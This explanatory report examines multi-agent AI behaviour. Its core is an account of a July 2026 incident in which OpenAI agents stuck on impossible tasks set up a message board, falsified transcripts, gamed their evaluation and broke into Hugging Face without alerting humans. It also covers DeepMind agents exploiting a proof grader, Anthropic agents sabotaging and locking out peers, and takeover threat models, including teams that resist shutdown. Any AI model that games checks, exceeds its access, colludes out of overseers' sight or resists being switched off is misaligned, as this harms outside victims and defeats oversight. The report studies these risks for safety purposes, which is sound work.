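To apply the causal test to a deployed system, testers would first have to decide which variables matter, what single goal to ascribe to the group and which interventions to try. They would probably need a separate copy of the system, where they could change rewards, give agents new information or remove them without harming customers. The pollution study used 1,500 simulated cases that take a few minutes to run on a laptop, but with AI agents, each case might be a software project lasting several hours.

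The theory would need to change too, because Jørgensen and colleagues model groups that have settled into stable policies, whereas agents that learn from one another may keep changing their policies or cycle through them. They suggest allowing for approximately rational agents, but testers would still have to decide how much prediction error to accept. Testers should also compare the one-agent model with better alternatives than a model that predicts no change. For an orchestrated team, an obvious alternative is a model in which each subagent simply follows its latest instruction.

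Riedl's test is easier to run because it needs only logs. These may be the main evidence available after an incident such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. But the guessing game produces one number per agent per round, while deployed agents write code and messages at irregular times. Someone would have to turn this activity into comparable measurements and choose an outcome to predict from them. Riedl and Rosas say the theory doesn't determine the parts, the outcome or the timescale, so they recommend checking several choices.

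Large systems are also harder to test. A full breakdown of the information becomes impractical with six or more variables, so Riedl examined pairs and trios, but some coordination may appear only in larger groups. Ten agents form 45 pairs and 120 trios, while a thousand form 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million trios. Testers could sample the pairs, but they might miss a small group of agents working together inside a large system.

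For now, the most practical approach is probably to use statistical measures to find groups worth examining, then intervene in a copy of the system to learn whether each group pursues a goal. Finding no synergy shouldn't end the investigation if the agents are copies of one model.

### When "one or many" has no single answer

Both tests require someone to choose first how to describe the system. MacDermott and colleagues make the same point about individuals. If Mr Jones's sprinkler broke, he would have no agency in a model that included only the sprinkler and the grass, though he could still walk around his garden. The actor-critic pair is likewise one agent in one valid model and two in another.

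Once someone has chosen the variables and the interventions, how well a one-agent model predicts the results is a matter of fact. In the pollution study, treating countries as agents worked well under median voting and badly under a random dictator. Whether a group counts as one agent can still be a matter of degree, and two models may predict equally well. If copies of a model share a goal and always coordinate perfectly, no test of their ordinary work will distinguish one agent from a thousand. That would take a situation in which the two descriptions predict different behaviour, such as an offer that benefits one copy at the expense of the rest.

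It therefore helps to ask whether a group counts as one agent for a particular decision. Suppose the accounting software company wants to know whether shutting down its orchestrator would stop a plan to raise prices. If the subagents would restart the orchestrator or carry on with the plan, the company has to treat the team as one agent for that purpose, even if the subagents compete for computing time every day.

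## What the July 2026 Hugging Face incident shows about collective behaviour

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated found a way to message one another. They divided up work, made rules and recruited volunteers, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had set them up as a team, so the incident gives unusually direct evidence of how agents organise themselves.

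The most detailed account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Hjalmar Wijk, Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

### From separate tasks to a message board

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which each agent receives software with a known flaw and must use it to retrieve hidden data. It launched tens of thousands of agents with different budgets, and some ran for days. The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be exploited in the intended way, so OpenAI unintentionally gave many agents impossible tasks.

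Agents that got stuck looked for other ways to pass, and some noticed traces of other agents in a system they all used to download software. On July 8, an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 left a request for help there. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By July 13, the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

The agents soon worked out how to produce correct answers without doing the tasks, but they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject such answers. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so most of the group's effort went into overcoming an obstacle that didn't exist. The attack grew out of this effort, because agents hoped that Hugging Face's private data would reveal how the scorer worked. The agents could easily spread beliefs to one another, but they had little chance of discovering that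 this one was false, because an agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, before it could learn its result and tell the others.

### What the investigators could see

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long. They traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that posted them, and probably identified the agent responsible for six more. The records of the board therefore seem nearly complete.

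Nobody could read that much in six days, so AI agents did most of the analysis. These ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack; the rest had run on an unreleased OpenAI research model. The investigators found that the analysing agents made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were studying, which could make the coordination look more impressive than it was. More seriously, the investigators could not rule out that the model had lied to them, a warning that Platformer highlighted. The agents had also falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, although the cases the investigators found were small and obvious tests.

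OpenAI chose the dates and could remove non-public information from the published account. The agreed questions did not include how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI had also withdrawn the research model, so nobody could rerun it under different conditions. The message counts are therefore much better supported than any explanation of why the agents acted as they did.

### How an organisation formed

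About ten hours after the first message, a second agent with the same task as the board's founder discovered the board. Because the second agent had a much larger budget left, the founder sent it notes on everything the agents had found and let it take over the research. The successor decided to delegate work and sent hundreds of assignments.

While the successor was active, it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. Its share began at around 20% and fell to about 5% as other coordinators became busier. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had received work that came from the successor, directly or through others. With a sample this small, the true share of agents could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%, but even 17% is a lot for an agent that nobody had put in charge.

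Few of the messages were orders. Among messages sent from July 7 to 13, the investigators counted 37,386 that shared information or ideas, 19,261 questions or requests, and 3,810 that coordinated work, for example by assigning it or asking others to wait. They sorted messages by their opening words, so a reply that also assigned work could be counted as sharing information. Even so, the board seems to have worked more like a busy forum with some managers than a company run by one chief executive.

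The attack spread in the same way. The founder had asked whether anyone had login details for Hugging Face, and on July 10 another agent found some. Early the next day that agent got into part of the company's systems, and a second agent confirmed that the method worked. Hundreds of others then stopped their other work to join. Of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours, more than 90% joined, though some may have done so only briefly. New coordinators emerged and assigned agents to "lanes". The successor sent some assignments for the attack but did not lead it, and seemed to lose interest when the attack did not help with its own plans. Shutting down the most prominent coordinator of the first few days would probably not have stopped the attack.

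### Owners, vetoes and signatures

Agents working on the same files could undo one another's work, so they developed rules about who could change what. An "owner" was responsible for a shared resource. Agents used a "hold" to ask others to leave a resource alone and a "veto" to block a proposal. No one enforced these rules, but many agents followed them.

In one team, a shared file disappeared and its owner stopped responding. Another agent had a copy, but the rules allowed only the owner to replace the file. The agent with the copy considered whether breaking the rule would be worse than leaving the file missing, looked up how the team had handled an earlier absence, and announced a countdown. Nobody objected, so it restored the file. When the owner came back, it thanked the agent and left it in charge.

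The same rules were sometimes almost meaningless. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes and went ahead when none came. Another found that someone had changed its files despite a hold, and suspected that whoever did it was reckless or malicious. Agents also made poor forecasts. They noticed that their systems sometimes restarted in waves, and one agent predicted the next wave from very little evidence. It urged a whole team to prepare, but the wave didn't come when predicted.

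Anyone could post under any name, which caused trouble. On July 13, an agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another agent and set off an action nobody wanted. Agents then began to sign important messages cryptographically, so that readers could check whether two messages came from the same sender. By the end of that day, 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. Signatures did not show whether a sender should be obeyed, and at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

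Some conventions had more than one inventor. An agent set up a personal mailbox on July 9, but nobody used it. About five hours later another agent, apparently unaware of the first, set up one too because the main list had become too long. Other agents copied the second version, and one of the copies eventually held 124 messages.

### Agents that gave up their own chances

Some experiments the agents wanted to try could crash the run of the agent that tried them, or make it fail its task. The successor appointed recruiters to find volunteers, usually agents with little budget left. Early on, one agent agreed to a dangerous test and never reported back. After about ten minutes, the others concluded that the loss was permanent and warned everyone not to repeat the test.

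Recruiters could be insistent. One agent promised to take part in an experiment, then tried to delay it by two hours. Another pressed it to keep its word, arguing that the scorer would reject its answer anyway and that the results could save hundreds of others. The first agent noted that its "gut" was against wasting its remaining budget, but concluded, "Rational expected aggregate: sacrifice". The investigators did not establish whether it went through with the experiment.

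How much altruism this took depends on what the volunteer had to lose. Suppose an agent gives up a chance p of passing its own task, and n other agents each become more likely to pass by an amount g. If it gives each of the others a weight w compared with its own success, it should volunteer when

w × n × g > p

Suppose an agent thinks it has only a 2% chance of passing and could raise the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each. It should volunteer if w is above 0.02/3, or about 0.007, so caring about another agent's success 1% as much as its own would be enough. If its chance of passing were 50%, w would have to be above about 0.17. These numbers are invented, but many of the volunteers did think they had already ruined their chances. One that still had a very large budget agreed after reasoning that its own utility was "maybe already near zero".

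Agents with more to lose are better evidence, and at least one of them held back. It had proposed a type of experiment that others then carried out, and it prepared a more ambitious version to run as it finished its own task. Minutes before submitting, it cancelled the experiment because it judged the risk to its own result too high. This looks like a modest concern for others that gave way when helping put the agent's own result at risk.

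Still, agents with no concern for others would have behaved differently. The investigators noticed no agents that used others' discoveries without contributing anything themselves. Agents rarely made explicit deals to exchange help. They often shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and some passed on their notes as their runs were ending.

### Agents that hesitated or refused

Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but these doubts rarely changed what they did. One agent reasoned that although the attack was out of scope, it should continue because its task was impossible and there were "peers doing it". Another decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, but kept using the access it had.

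One agent did refuse, concluding that another agent's activity was malicious and that it should stay away. In a different case, an agent asked the board for consent to email a researcher and request access to a dataset. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering, and the agent that had asked complied. The vetoing agent had the same name as the one that had found the Hugging Face login details, so it seems to have objected to manipulating a person while taking part in the break-in.

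No agent in the transcripts alerted a human, and a search of the full set found only between three and six that considered it. Some thought reporting was not their task, or saw no way to do it but did not look for one. Others took their concerns to the board instead, as if the other agents were the proper authority. A group of agents can develop vetoes and rules of procedure without any member being willing to tell outsiders what the group is doing.

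### A collective agent, a crowd or one policy?

There are at least three ways to describe the group in the incident. It may have been a collective agent with an aim of its own, a crowd of agents that all had the same reason to cheat, or a single learned policy that ran in many copies and reacted to the same messages. More than one description may be right.

The handover from founder to successor is good evidence for a collective agent, because another agent continued the work. The sacrifices are also good evidence, because they make more sense as steps towards a group's goal than towards a volunteer's. The agents spoke of a "collective" and a "swarm". The LessWrong post *When models identify as a swarm* argues that such labels matter because a model's picture of itself can affect its behaviour, and people associate swarms with destructive behaviour as well as intelligence.

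But an agent's description of itself can be wrong. Rao warns in *Walter Mitty Effects* that both the agents and the people interpreting them can tell stories about the incident that go beyond the evidence, and that success can make a false story look true. For example, the founder thought that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time, when it had inspired many of them itself. The agents also had rules for particular files and proposals, but no procedure for deciding what the group believed or wanted. Most members already wanted to get past the scorer, so ascribing that goal to the group does little to help predict what they would do.

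A shared incentive explains which agents joined the attack. The investigators had an AI agent label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several motives for each.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to the task or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared computers or login details | 66 |
| Curiosity about what they might find | 44 |
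| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Restarting the software they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators did not check these labels in detail, but the gap between 97 and 25 is large. Most agents seem to have joined because they expected the attack to be useful, and only a minority seem to have joined because another agent told them to.

The board's history also fits a crowd. On July 6 OpenAI replaced the download system, which erased an earlier message board. New agents started on July 7 and were exchanging messages again within a day, and the board that PHASEONE10841 founded was not the first of the new ones. In Critch's terms, the process was robust, because it produced a similar result with different agents. However, an incentive alone doesn't explain why agents helped others to their own disadvantage. The incentive wasn't enough to make agents join,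 either. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents and 30% of them had impossible tasks, 6,000 had the incentive, and at most a fifth of those were on the board. The others may never have found it. The investigators studied only agents that found the board, so they could not compare them with agents that didn't.

The remaining interpretation starts from the fact that about 95% of the attackers were copies of one model. Copies that reason the same way can understand one another with little explanation, and the investigators often saw agents respond at once to messages that seemed too short to make sense. Copies can also share mistakes, such as believing that a scorer read their records. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, warns that if something in a shared situation makes one copy misbehave, many others are likely to misbehave too, even if none of them has a lasting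 hidden goal.

*Liquid intelligence*, another LessWrong post, suggests that copies also have a reason to cooperate, an idea it credits to the researcher David Krueger. If an agent knows that its partner is an exact copy that will make the same choice, it doesn't have to fear that the partner will take advantage of it. If the companies deciding whether to keep or drop their checks were two such copies, both would keep them. But in the reasoning the investigators quote, agents talk about helping peers and the collective, not about predicting what a copy would do. They also had different tasks and budgets, so they were not in identical positions.

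Training may be a simpler explanation. A researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training models to work as subagents made them more willing to defer to others. An agent trained this way might accept an assignment from a stranger on the board much as it would from a legitimate orchestrator. That would explain the obedience, and perhaps the sacrifices, without assuming the group has a mind of its own.

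Evidence from other cases is inconclusive. Anderson reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 using public code repositories to coordinate across separate tests, so the behaviour is not unique to one OpenAI model. But Anthropic probably trains its models to work as subagents too. The blog Lawyers, Guns & Money mentions an earlier OpenAI incident in which agents that were not doing a cybersecurity task set up message boards on a German wiki. If this is accurate, agents can start to communicate without anything like ExploitGym, although those agents may also have been stuck on their tasks.

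Experiments could separate the three readings, because they predict different results when someone changes the group.

| Change | Collective agent | Crowd with one incentive | One policy in many copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some agents on the board receive tasks they can solve | They keep working for the group | They solve their tasks and leave | They stay if training made them defer to other agents |
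| Half the agents run on an unrelated model without training in teamwork | The group absorbs them into its roles | They join if their tasks are impossible | They cooperate much less |
| New agents with a different incentive replace all the old ones, but the board remains | The old aim survives | The aim changes with the incentive | The outcome depends on how the model reacts to the old messages |

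The incident included something close to the last of these changes. Early on July 12, a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same moment, including the most important coordinators of the attack, and activity fell sharply. But so many ordinary members also stopped that the fall is weak evidence about whether the group could have replaced its leaders. After July 13, a later set of agents rediscovered the board and adopted the practice of signing messages. The investigators could not check whether these agents also resumed the old projects, because OpenAI had only allowed them to study an earlier period.

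For now, the most plausible account combines the last two readings. On this account, impossible tasks gave agents a reason to look for help, and they were quick to trust and obey one another because they shared a model, probably one with some training in teamwork. Calling a group an agent is most useful for particular teams, such as the one that replaced its missing owner, because one could predict that team's next steps from its aim and rules. Formal tests of collective agency would need interventions that nobody has made.

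### How close was this to a takeover?

In her own essay, published separately from the investigation, Cotra compared the incident with the cheating that researchers had documented six months earlier and wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". *Alone again*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes an early version of this sentence. The version in Platformer adds that the takeover would begin with the AI company itself. Cotra argues that another jump of this size in scale, cooperation and ambition could lead agents to maintain a hidden presence inside the company, and that increasingly capable models might then join them.

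The figure describes how far AI behaviour has moved along a path, rather than a probability. Nobody has measured that path, so two people could agree on every fact about the incident and still disagree about the figure. One reader who replied to Cotra considered several ways AI could seize power, such as a sudden robot coup or a biological weapon, and thought most of them would not be available within six months. Cotra makes the narrower claim that agents will probably become capable in that period of setting up a hidden deployment, which would be the first step.

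Others dismissed the whole incident as hype ahead of OpenAI's stock market listing. Lawyers, Guns & Money replies that a company seeking hype would hardly have kept the earlier wiki incident secret. The Hugging Face attack also had an outside victim, and the investigators saw over a thousand transcripts, so it is hard to believe that OpenAI invented the events.

There are better reasons to think Cotra's figure is too high. The agents aimed almost all their deception at an automated scorer, and the investigators found only rare, weak attempts to hide from people. Anderson notes that the group kept to the unambitious goal of passing its test. OpenAI had also turned off monitoring for these evaluations and used models less inclined to refuse hacking requests, so the same agents might have achieved much less under normal safeguards.

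Cotra's strongest evidence is how quickly the agents organised. In less than a week, they went from one request for help to a group with coordinators, recruiters, vetoes and signatures. Many of them knew that they were doing wrong, but none warned a human. Their goal was modest and came from the test, so the incident does not show whether a group like this would organise as readily around a goal that threatened people. The investigators' agreement with OpenAI did not cover what the agents would have done in other circumstances.

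## Experiments on agreement, cheating and dissent in groups of AI agents

Experiments can vary the model and the number of agents, which nobody can do with the Hugging Face attack. Several teams have used them to find out whether someone who had tested each agent alone could predict what a group of them would do. The simplest experiments give agents a choice with no right answer, so each agent has little basis for choosing except what the others choose.

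### Following the majority

In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) divided groups of agents evenly between two meaningless options, the letters k and z. They picked one agent at random, showed it a list of the others' current choices and asked which option it wanted to support. They repeated this until each agent had chosen about ten times. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds, and nothing in the prompt told them to agree. Groups of 50 agents running on Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo became unanimous in all 20 simulations. Groups running on Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. *Science Advances* published a version of the paper in 2026, *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*, which reports the same main findings.

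For nine of the ten models, one formula gives a good estimate of how likely an agent is to choose the first option:

P = ½ × [1 + tanh(β × m)]

Here m is the first option's lead, which runs from −1 (nobody has chosen it) to 1 (everybody has), and tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1. The researchers call β the "majority force" because it measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. Suppose 60% of the group has chosen k, so that m is 0.2. An agent with a β of 0 ignores this and chooses k half the time. With a β of 1 it chooses k about 60% of the time, so the lead stays about the same. With a β of 3 it chooses k 77% of the time, so the lead grows. Physicists use the same formula in a simple model of a magnet, whose atoms tend to line up with one another.

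Large groups find it harder to agree, partly because they contain more potential dissenters. Even if all the others have chosen k, an agent with a β of 2 still chooses z about 1.8% of the time. That means about one dissenter in a group of 50, which will therefore often be unanimous by chance, but 18 in a group of 1,000. De Marzo and colleagues estimate that a group of N agents can reach full agreement in a reasonable time only if

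β > ½ × ln N

which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. In addition, most models' majority force weakened as the group grew, although they could still count long lists about as well as short ones. Together, these effects put the largest group that could agree at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the required β at 1,000 agents, the largest group the researchers tested, so they found no limit for it.

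These models date from 2023 and 2024, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. Models that scored higher on a general knowledge test could generally agree in larger groups, so current models may manage very large ones, but this trend was found in only a handful of old models. Agreement also falls far short of cooperation. These agents had no work to divide and no aim to pursue, and De Marzo told ScienceAlert that the results don't show that agents can work together on complex tasks.

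Following the majority is harmless when the options are meaningless, but models sometimes also follow it when it is wrong. Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, describes a follow-up in which models had to say, for example, which of two lines matched a third. They were always right when they answered alone. They began to give wrong answers when the researchers told them that others had done so, and did this more often if the others were described as "scientists" or "judges" than as "kids" or "chatbots".

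### Opinions that the agents would not have chosen

On most real questions, a model already leans one way. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeated the experiment with nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, such as "pro-immigration" and "anti-immigration". They added the model's bias, h, to the formula:

P = ½ × [1 + tanh(β × (m + h))]

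If β is 2 and the bias h is 0.2, an agent in an evenly split group chooses the option it leans towards 69% of the time, and the group soon settles on that option. But if all the others have chosen the opposite, the agent follows its own leaning only 4% of the time, so a group that starts on the other side stays there. If h is 0.5, it does so 12% of the time, and every agent that switches makes the next more likely to switch, until the group settles on the option its agents lean towards. With β at 2, a group that starts on the other side switches only if h is above about 0.27.

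Groups of 50 agents behaved much as the formula predicts. When agents running on Gemma 3 27B started evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", they settled on self-identification. When 45 of the 50 started with biological sex classification, nearly every group stayed with it. Groups running on the same model always returned to renewable energy when the alternative was fossil fuels. The researchers calculate that a group could get stuck on the option it doesn't lean towards for more than 60% of the opinion pairs with Gemma, about 60% with a small Gemini 2.5 model and about 30% with GPT-5 mini.

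A temporary minority can have the same effect. De Marzo and colleagues added 35 agents that always supported biological sex classification to a group of 50. The group changed sides and did not change back after the 35 left. On renewable energy, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect. For some other pairs, the researchers report that a minority of less than 10% was enough.

The researchers call this collective misalignment, by which they mean only that a group has settled on an option it would not have reached from an even split. The 100 pairs of options include tea and coffee, and no agent did anything harmful. The agents also had no evidence to consult, and the researchers had switched their reasoning off or set it to the minimum. The experiment is good evidence that a group can hold an opinion its members don't lean towards, but much weaker evidence that agents which refuse to cause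 harm when alone would agree to it in a group.

### How group size changes a bias

In those experiments every agent could see the whole group. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied agents that met only in pairs. At each meeting, both agents chose one of two words, and each gained 100 points if the words matched or lost 50 if they didn't. Agents remembered their last five meetings and knew nothing about the rest of the group. Running a language model for every choice would have been too expensive in large groups, so the researchers recorded how likely each model was to choose each word for all 1,365 possible memories, and simulated the game from those records. Direct runs with the models gave closely matching results.

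They tested four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, on eleven pairs of words, and compared the word an agent tended to choose before interacting with others to the word the group agreed on. Interaction sometimes amplified a bias. For example, agents that already favoured "Mexican" over "American" agreed on it even more often. Interaction could also create a bias. GPT-4o agents had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but groups of three agreed on "African" in 60% of runs, groups of ten in 72%, groups of 100 in 98% and groups of 1,000 practically always. In other cases, interaction reversed a bias. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay", a reversal that tests on groups of four alone would have missed.

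The group size at which the result became certain also varied, from two agents for Llama with "short" and "tall" to about 10,000 for QwQ-32B with "Black" and "White".

To explain why large groups are so predictable, Flint and colleagues used a mean-field model, which describes an infinitely large group by its averages. It calculates how the share of agents with each possible memory changes as agents meet. Once everyone remembers only one word, the shares stop changing, so in principle the group could stay with either word. Whether it does depends on what happens if a few agents then say the other one. For some pairs of words, the disturbance dies out if the group has agreed on the favoured word but spreads if it has agreed on the other. For other pairs, it dies out in both cases, but a group that starts with empty memories moves towards the favoured word. With "less" and "more", a large Llama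 group never settled, because disturbances spread whichever word was ahead. Small groups are less predictable because a few chance matches early on can lead everyone to settle on the less favoured word before the average tendency has had time to show.

An agent's first choice was a poor predictor of the group's behaviour. But the simulation contained nothing except the responses of single agents, so someone who knew how an agent responds to every history it might have with others could have predicted what the group would do. A tester can check 1,365 histories in a word game, but an agent that writes software with colleagues has far too many possible histories to check.

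Group size had opposite effects in the two sets of experiments. Larger groups found it harder to agree when each agent read a list of everyone's choices, but agreed more predictably when each remembered only five meetings. This is probably because the list grows with the group, which weakened most models' tendency to follow the majority, while the memory stays at five meetings. A safety test on a small group may therefore be misleading in either direction.

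There is no general rule for how many determined agents it takes to change a group's habits. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) found that in groups of small open models, the share needed ranged from a few per cent to a clear majority, depending on the word the group used and the word the minority wanted.

In both of their studies, Flint and colleagues used groups in which all agents ran on the same model and any two could meet. They state that a shared preference for one word over another is not a conflict with human values.

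### A cheat that spread and the agents that objected

In September 2026, Google DeepMind published *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*. The researchers had only meant to study how agents collaborate. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, they asked 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro to prove 71 mathematical conjectures in a formal language that a computer can check. Each agent had its own mathematical persona. The agents could use a public board and private messages, and a shared library automatically published every proof that the grading program accepted. The researchers forbade cheating and warned the agents that the system would detect it.

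In just under an hour, the agents solved 37 of the problems honestly. Then one of them got stuck and found a flaw in the grader. Others came across its false proofs in the library, worked out the method and copied it. Within 27 minutes, false proofs had used up the other 34 problems. The Next Web gives these figures for how the agents responded:

| Response | Share of agents |
|---|---|
| Dismissed the rule and cheated | 9% |
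| Refused at first, then cheated | 5% |
| Objected to the cheating | 24% |
| Never noticed it | 62% |

The 24 objectors outnumbered the 14 cheats but failed to stop them. Each problem belonged permanently to whichever agent first submitted an accepted proof, so the cheats only had to get theirs accepted first. The library also spread their method. Objectors could complain to what they took to be the organisers, but nobody read the complaints until the run was over. The result depended on these arrangements as well as on how many agents cheated and how many objected, so those numbers alone would not have been enough to predict it.

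The agents that changed their minds had at least two reasons. One had seen others cheat without consequences and concluded that the warning "now appears to be a bluff". Another saw the problems running out and decided to cheat faster, responding to competition as the companies in Critch's production web do. Repeating the run without the first-come rule would help to separate the effect of competition from that of learning from peers.

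The objectors also acted against the cheating. One audited the library and privately warned three others that the proofs were worthless. Another confirmed the flaw, refused to use it, reported it and left the simulation. Some organised a boycott or demanded that the cheating agents lose their credit, and The Indian Express reports that agents also proposed repairs to the checking system. The objectors relied on the same library and messages that had spread the cheat, which is partly why the researchers prefer monitored channels to a ban on communication.

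All 100 agents ran on the same model, so sharing weights doesn't guarantee that copies will respond to temptation in the same way. Their personas differed, and so did what they had read by the time they had to choose. No agent in the Hugging Face transcripts alerted a human, whereas these agents had an explicit rule to appeal to and an obvious place to complain. At least one agent suspected a test, and some may have behaved well for that reason. The Next Web reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs, so it was not a one-off, but the runs all involved one model and one kind of task.

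### Newer models

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) tested more recent models. In one experiment, four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, but each agent also had facts of its own, which together favoured the better one. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of 400 discussions. Groups running on the other models did so in 17% to 36%, worse than tossing a coin, because the shared facts misled them.

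In another experiment, Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program in three different languages, without telling them about each other. Agents sabotaged each other's work, and some locked the others out of the machine. With Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce, whereas most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or not at all. But in some of the Mythos 5 truces, one agent had first shut the others out and later let them back in. Anthropic warns that more capable models can also use force more quickly.

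Agents can also act alike without influencing one another. In an early version of an experiment in which agents built a game together, 18 of 30 gave their code branches identical names. All the agents ran on the same model and started at the same time, so they were probably not imitating one another. Someone who saw only the result could easily mistake it for agreement.

Company simulations of whole societies are harder to interpret. Emergence, a startup that helps businesses build AI applications, ran one called Emergence World 2 for 16 days. Barkley (2026), in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*, reports the company's claims that agents gave in to social pressure, tried to hide their actions and voted to "kill" another agent. He describes seven identical worlds, each run by different AI models. With so few worlds, it is hard to tell a model's tendencies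 from chance. The company also chose which crises to introduce, and agents may treat "killing" a simulated character as part of a game. Such a simulation can suggest what to test next, but it is poor evidence of how often agents would behave this way elsewhere.

### What carries over to stronger systems

The evidence on conformity is mixed. De Marzo and colleagues found that more capable models followed the majority more closely, while in Anthropic's tests the strongest model was the best at overcoming a misleading consensus. These findings could both be true if capable agents follow others when they have no other information and rely on evidence when they have some. Testing the same models on both kinds of task would show whether this is right. Even groups of Mythos 5 agents did worse than one agent that had all the facts.

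Cheating could spread faster among stronger agents, because they would find flaws sooner and need fewer examples to copy a method. But the same abilities would help objectors recognise false proofs and repair the grader. Conformity, contagion and dissent have all occurred in these experiments, but the DeepMind case study can't show which would prevail elsewhere. The cheats won in a setup where the rules rewarded speed and nobody read the complaints. The researchers could repeat the run with someone who reads the complaints and can cancel false proofs, to find out how much of the result was due to the agents and how much to the rules.

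## How catastrophic threat models change when there is no single agent

The agents that cheated in Google DeepMind's experiment spoiled a mathematics test, but a catastrophe would require much more. The classical threat model assumes that a single entity acquires an unintended goal, seeks power, hides what it is doing and takes control. In a group of agents, developers might train one model, testers might examine one instance, and the agents that end up in control might come from several companies.

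The table compares the five shapes from the first section. "Easier" means a step could happen more easily than with a single integrated agent, which is bad for people. The entries are judgements, and the rest of the section gives the reasons for them.

| Step | One integrated agent | Many copies of one model | Orchestrated hierarchy | Market of agents | Mixed human and AI institution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
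| Unintended goal | Holds | Holds, and one training error reaches every copy | Easier: the team can have a goal that no member has | Harder: the agents share no goal | Holds loosely: incentives can override the official goal |
| Power-seeking | Holds | Depends on whether copies care about more than their own tasks | Easier: short tasks can add up to open-ended growth | Can happen without intent: agents that gain resources spread | Easier: institutions can already own property and lobby |
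| Concealment | Holds | Much easier if the copies decide alike | Easier if only the orchestrator knows the plan | Harder: rivals may gain by exposing a plot | Often unnecessary |
| Takeover | Holds | Easier to coordinate, but one developer may be able to stop every copy | Holds if the orchestrator can keep the team together | Harder as a sudden seizure, easier as a slow loss of control | Harder as a sudden seizure, easier as a slow loss of control |

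### Goals that belong to the group

If developers accidentally train a harmful goal into a model, every copy has it, so the first step of the classical threat model applies to copies with little change. But an orchestrated team can have a goal that nobody trained into any of its members. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of moderation bots on a social network. Each bot has a narrow job, such as filtering out posts that users dislike or keeping users on the site longer, but together the bots could systematically shift users' political views.

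This counts as a goal if the group compensates when something gets in the way. If users' views began to drift back, and the bots' combined behaviour changed in a way that pushed them again, ascribing a political goal to the group would help predict what it did. Otherwise the shift would only be a side effect. Hammond and colleagues say this part of their account is speculative, and in early 2025 they knew of no collective agency among advanced AI agents that posed an obvious risk. The Hugging Face attack is the nearest case since then, but most of the agents that joined it already had the same aim individually.

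Developers could therefore train every model perfectly and still get a harmful goal from the way the models are connected. But such a goal may be easier to correct than one in a single model's weights, because an orchestrated team's plans are usually in files that people can read and edit, while nobody can reliably read a goal from weights.

### Gaining power together

An agent whose task ends on Friday has little reason to gather resources for next year. But agents in a team come to rely on one another, and Hammond and colleagues suggest this could give the team a drive to preserve itself that no member has. At the accounting software company, the agent that fixes bugs can't finish without the agent that runs the tests, which needs the agent that manages the company's rented computers. Each might restart the agents it depends on so that it can finish its own job. An operator who tried to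 switch one of them off would then meet resistance, even though no agent cared about its own survival.

In a market, agents can gain power even if none of them seeks it. Suppose that 1% of the agents in a market bargain aggressively for computing power. Their owners profit, other owners copy them, and the ratio of aggressive agents to others grows by 10% each month. After four years there are almost as many aggressive agents as others, because 1.1⁴⁸ ≈ 97. Competition selected for the behaviour, so it makes little difference whether any agent values power.

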